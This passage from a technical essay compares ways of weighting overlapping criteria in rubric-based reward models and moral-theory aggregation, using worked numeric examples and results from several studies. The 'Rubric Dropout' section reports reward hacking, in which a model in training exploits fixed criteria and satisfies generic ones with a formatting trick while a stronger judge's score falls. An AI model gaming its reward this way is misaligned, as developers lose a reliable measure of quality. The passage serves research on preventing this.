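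Importance weights don't correct for the number of criteria. If benefits and drawbacks are each twice as important as any recommendation criterion, the first answer wins by 4/7 to 3/7. With a fourth recommendation criterion the answers tie, and with a fifth the second answer wins again. If the model rates all the criteria equally important, weighting changes nothing.

Experts can also misjudge which criteria matter most. Aich and colleagues checked expert-assigned weights against the judgments of their simulated panel. In 10 of the 48 rubrics they could compare, experts tended to give more weight to the criteria the panel judged less essential.

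### Weighting by correlation

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, measure overlap directly. For each question, the system writes eight answers, and a judge compares every pair of them on every criterion. This gives each answer a win rate on each criterion. The weight of criterion k is then proportional to

σₖ × Σ (1 − ρₖₗ), summed over the other criteria l,

where σₖ is the spread of its win rates after rescaling and ρₖₗ is its correlation with criterion l. The method blends these weights with importance weights set in advance.

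A small calculation shows how much of the double counting this removes. Suppose n criteria are uncorrelated and equally spread, and one of them appears m times. Before blending, its copies have a total share of

m / (2m + n − 2).

With five criteria, adding a second copy of one raises its combined share of the weight from 20% to 28.6%, compared with 33.3% under equal weights. The formula removes about a third of the excess. However many copies someone adds, the share stays below one half. In the five-view example, the ranking by average reverses only when deontology (D) has more than 5/6 of the weight, so adding copies of D can't reverse it. But at α = 0.25, a share of 28.6% is enough for D to fill the tail and reverse the CVaR ranking.

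The formula can also give extra weight to a view that disagrees with the others. The example has only two answers, and D ranks them in the opposite order to the other four views. D's correlation with each of those views is therefore −1, while the four correlate perfectly with one another. This makes D's sum 8 and each of the others' 2. D gets half of the total weight because the formula treats the agreement of four separate theories as if it were repetition.

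Shen and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 63.0 on four benchmarks after training with the full method, 61.5 with weights based on entropy but not correlations, and 60.2 with the preset importance weights alone. These results may understate the value of correcting for overlap, because each question had only three to five criteria and the prompt for writing them included an instruction to avoid duplicates. But the same language model judged both the training answers and the benchmarks, which may have inflated the scores.

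The method also replaces the weighted average with a measure of how far an answer is from the best and worst values observed, using its weighted win rates as coordinates. An ordinary average with the same weights scored only 59.8. However, copying a criterion still changes the distances, even when the copies divide the original weight equally. With k copies, each coordinate difference is 1/k of the original. Together, the copies contribute only 1/k as much to the squared distance as the original did, so the criterion counts for less.

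### Weighting by entropy

In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) use safety rules, such as respecting privacy and avoiding discrimination, which are closer to ethical principles. They selected ten rules from a list of 100 with GPT-4's help, and a language model rated about 70,000 pairs of answers on each rule. They calculated the entropy H of each rule's ratings, which is higher when the ratings are spread more evenly over the possible scores.

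Rules with higher entropy were less accurate at identifying the answer people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on another. The method therefore weights each rule in proportion to exp(−H/2), where H is the rule's entropy. This weighting outperformed equal weights on the safety tasks of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models.

Weighting rules by entropy addresses reliability, not overlap. An exact copy of a rule has the same entropy as the original, so both get the same weight and the rule still counts twice. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee useful ratings. A rule that gives every answer the same score has zero entropy and would get 2.2 times the weight of a rule whose ratings are spread evenly over five scores. MatrixReward's formula would give the constant rule no weight. Such a rule can't affect the ranking under an average,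 but it can under CVaR.

### Dropping related criteria together

*Rubric Dropout* addresses a different harm, that a system in training can learn to exploit criteria that never change. Yang, Guo and colleagues trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters against an inexpensive judge and checked the answers with a stronger one. In the largest model's medical run, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% then fell, averaging 28.2% late in training, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Their remedy removes a random part of each rubric at every training step. Removing about half raised the stronger judge's late average from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions.

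Near-duplicates weaken this remedy, because one version often survives when another is removed. If r criteria express the same requirement and each is removed independently with probability f, all of them are removed with probability fʳ, which is 12.5% for three versions and f = 0.5. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes each group as a whole, which raises the probability to 50%.

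Removal in blocks raised the stronger judge's score by 0.8 to 2.8 points over independent removal, across two subjects and three model sizes. Most comparisons rest on one run of each kind. Only the 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions had two, with scores of 25.9 and 25.1 for block removal and 26.2 and 23.1 for independent removal. The reported gain of 2.8 points compares the later run of each kind (25.9 and 23.1). Averaging both runs reduces the gain to about 0.9.

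They also tried POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the sampled answers differ. It scored 27.0%, worse than using no remedy. Shen and colleagues also found that POW3R did worse than ordinary training.

Block Dropout doesn't change how much overlapping criteria count on average. Every criterion is equally likely to be kept, so a requirement with three versions still has about three times the influence of a single criterion over the whole of training, although it may go unrewarded at some steps.

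Even dropping individual views at random changes the average result of a tail rule. Suppose a developer removes two of the five views at each step and gives the rest equal weight. D remains 60% of the time, with a third of the weight, and the frank answer's CVaR at α = 0.25 is then 3. Otherwise it is 9. The expected CVaR is 5.4, compared with 4.2 for the full list, so random removal makes the rule less cautious here.

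The following table shows D's share of the weight after someone adds an exact copy of it to the list of five, assuming all the views are equally important, equally spread and uncorrelated across answers.

| Method | D's share |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 33.3% |
| Importance weights | 33.3% |
| Entropy-based weights | 33.3% |
| Block Dropout | 33.3% in expectation |
| Correlation-based weights | 28.6% |
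| Credence weighting | 20% |

### The case for keeping overlapping criteria

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, deliberately leave most overlap in place. They prompt a language model to write criteria in five roles (user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist) and delete a criterion only if its wording exactly matches an earlier one. They keep the other overlapping criteria because something that several roles ask for may be especially important, and because merging requires judging which criteria overlap, and that judgment can be biased.

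They tested the alternative by asking a language model to merge overlapping criteria and remove conflicting ones. Accuracy fell for every model they tried. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it fell from 59.2% to 52.7% on one benchmark and from 56.9% to 43.7% on another. Removing the conflicting criteria may have caused much of the loss, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of merging.

Aich and colleagues give another reason for caution about merging criteria. When they merged criteria in good rubrics, the average relevance of the remaining criteria rose by 1.5 standard deviations, simply because a compound criterion touches on more of the task. They consider compound criteria a fault, because a judge must give one verdict on several requirements. A developer who used average relevance to choose between lists would therefore tend to favour those with merged criteria.

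The results of Fu and colleagues also help to separate agreement from variety. The next table gives accuracy for a 3-billion-parameter model.

| Source of the criteria | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One generic evaluator, asked once | 40.3% | 40.9% |
| One generic evaluator, asked five times | 43.9% | 45.1% |
| Five roles | 51.2% | 55.1% |

Asking the same evaluator five times produced about a third of the improvement that five roles did, and some of that third probably came from new criteria in later attempts. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from variety. Agreement between roles may still be informative, but no test removed the overlap while keeping everything else the same.

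### When repetition is evidence

Yazdani and colleagues give a condition under which agreement does count as evidence. Their method assumes that all the criteria in a rubric reflect one underlying quality, and that the verdicts are independent once that quality is fixed. It then estimates the quality that best explains all the verdicts together. One of the models they trained scored 1.7 points higher with this method than with ordinary rubric rewards.

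High correlation is compatible with this condition. Suppose half of all answers are good, and each of two criteria passes 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, independently. The verdicts then have a correlation of 0.64. An answer that passes one criterion has a 90% chance of being good, and an answer that passes both has a 98.8% chance, so the second verdict is valuable.

Suppose instead that the second criterion repeats the first one's verdict 64% of the time and otherwise flips a coin. The correlation is again 0.64, but an answer that passes both is still only 90% likely to be good. The two cases produce verdicts in the same proportions: 41% of answers pass both, 41% fail both, and 18% pass only one. Any statistic computed from the verdicts alone is therefore the same in both cases. Correlation-based weights would discount the second criterion equally in each, which is a serious limitation.

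Telling the two cases apart requires an outside measure of quality. Among good answers, the two verdicts have a correlation of zero in the first case and 0.45 in the second. A developer could therefore have experts rate some answers and check whether the verdicts are still correlated among answers of equal quality. Knowing where the criteria came from also helps. Repetition is probably an artefact if one language model wrote three versions of the same age limit in a single list, but probably not if several people who hadn't seen one another's lists all included honesty.

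Overlap is harder to handle among moral theories because they disagree about what makes an answer good, and there is no agreed outside measure. Agreement between two prompts for deontology can be evidence of what deontology implies, but it gives no reason to believe deontology more. When deontology and virtue ethics agree, adding their credences already gives that agreement its due weight. Discounting it as overlap would give the theories less weight than the developer thinks they deserve. A developer who takes independent lists as evidence that honesty matters should explicitly raise the credence assigned to honesty, by an amount that reflects the strength of the evidence rather than the number of entries.

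### Weights that resist clones

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) treat near-duplicates more formally in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, though their clones are similar answers, not similar evaluators. They show that adding near-copies of an answer to the dataset can noticeably change the rewards produced by the standard way of fitting a reward model.

This happens because a standard reward model ranks answers by Borda count, and near-copies change which answers each one is compared with. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others with probability 0.6, so its count is 0.60. B beats A with probability 0.4 and always beats C, so its count is 0.70. If the dataset contains three more copies of A, and annotators choose between copies at random, A's count falls to 0.54 and B's to 0.52. A now wins, mainly because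 B is compared more often with A, which most annotators prefer.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang's solution gives an answer less weight as the number of similar answers in the dataset grows. They prove that near-copies then have only a small effect on the learned rewards. In the example, if A and its copies share the weight of one answer, B wins by 0.70 to 0.57. Their case study, which used answers written by a language model, illustrates the same contrast between the standard and weighted methods.

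The theorem doesn't apply to lists of reward models, but a developer could adapt the idea of sharing weight. Every reward model would score the same large set of answers, and the developer would measure the average difference between each pair of models' scores and make models with similar scores share weight. Exact copies would then share their original weight, as they do under credence weighting. The measure should be the difference in scores rather than the correlation, because correlation ignores constant shifts that can change a tail rule's choice.

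Weighting models by similarity is a poor substitute for using credences, though. Suppose a developer has 60% credence in consequentialism, spread over three versions that nearly always agree, and 20% each in deontology and virtue ethics. Weighting by similarity would cut consequentialism's share to about a third, even though the developer is no less confident in it. The method makes more sense when a developer has no credences and would otherwise weight every model equally. Even then, the result depends on the test questions, because models that agree about everyday advice may disagree sharply about dilemmas.

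### General and specific principles

Developers can also avoid overlap by writing fewer, broader principles. Kundu and colleagues (2023) tested an extreme version of this in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. They trained dialogue models with feedback from a language model that followed either a list of specific principles or a single one, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models learned from the single principle to be generally harmless and to express no desire for power, but more detailed lists still gave finer control over particular harms. The models were much weaker than today's, so a current model might learn more from a single principle.

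More recent comparisons are indirect. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, one method gave each answer a single overall score, while another scored each criterion separately and rescaled the scores before combining them. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 54.8 on the benchmarks with the first method and 55.6 with the second. An older 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.3 with both. Separating the criteria made little difference on these benchmarks, although the two methods also differed in how they rescaled the scores.

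*Rubric Dropout* suggests that criteria general enough to appear on every list, such as "uses clear language", carry a risk because a system can learn one formatting trick that satisfies them everywhere. When Yang, Guo and colleagues dropped half of the criteria at random, demanding requirements improved most on science questions. The share of comparison criteria that the stronger judge accepted rose from 41.9% to 55.9%, while the share for giving examples rose only from 59.5% to 63.4%. These generic criteria concern style, so the result may not extend to a broad moral principle.

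With a single principle, the choice of aggregation rule no longer matters, and any caution has to come from how the judge weighs conflicting considerations, which the list of scores doesn't show. A mixed list can count the same concern twice. If a developer adds "respect people's trust" to the five views with equal weight, and the frank answer scores 3 on it for disclosing the relative's secret, the guarded answer wins under CVaR at α = 0.25. The new principle has a different name and a broader scope than D, but it acts as a second copy of D on this question.
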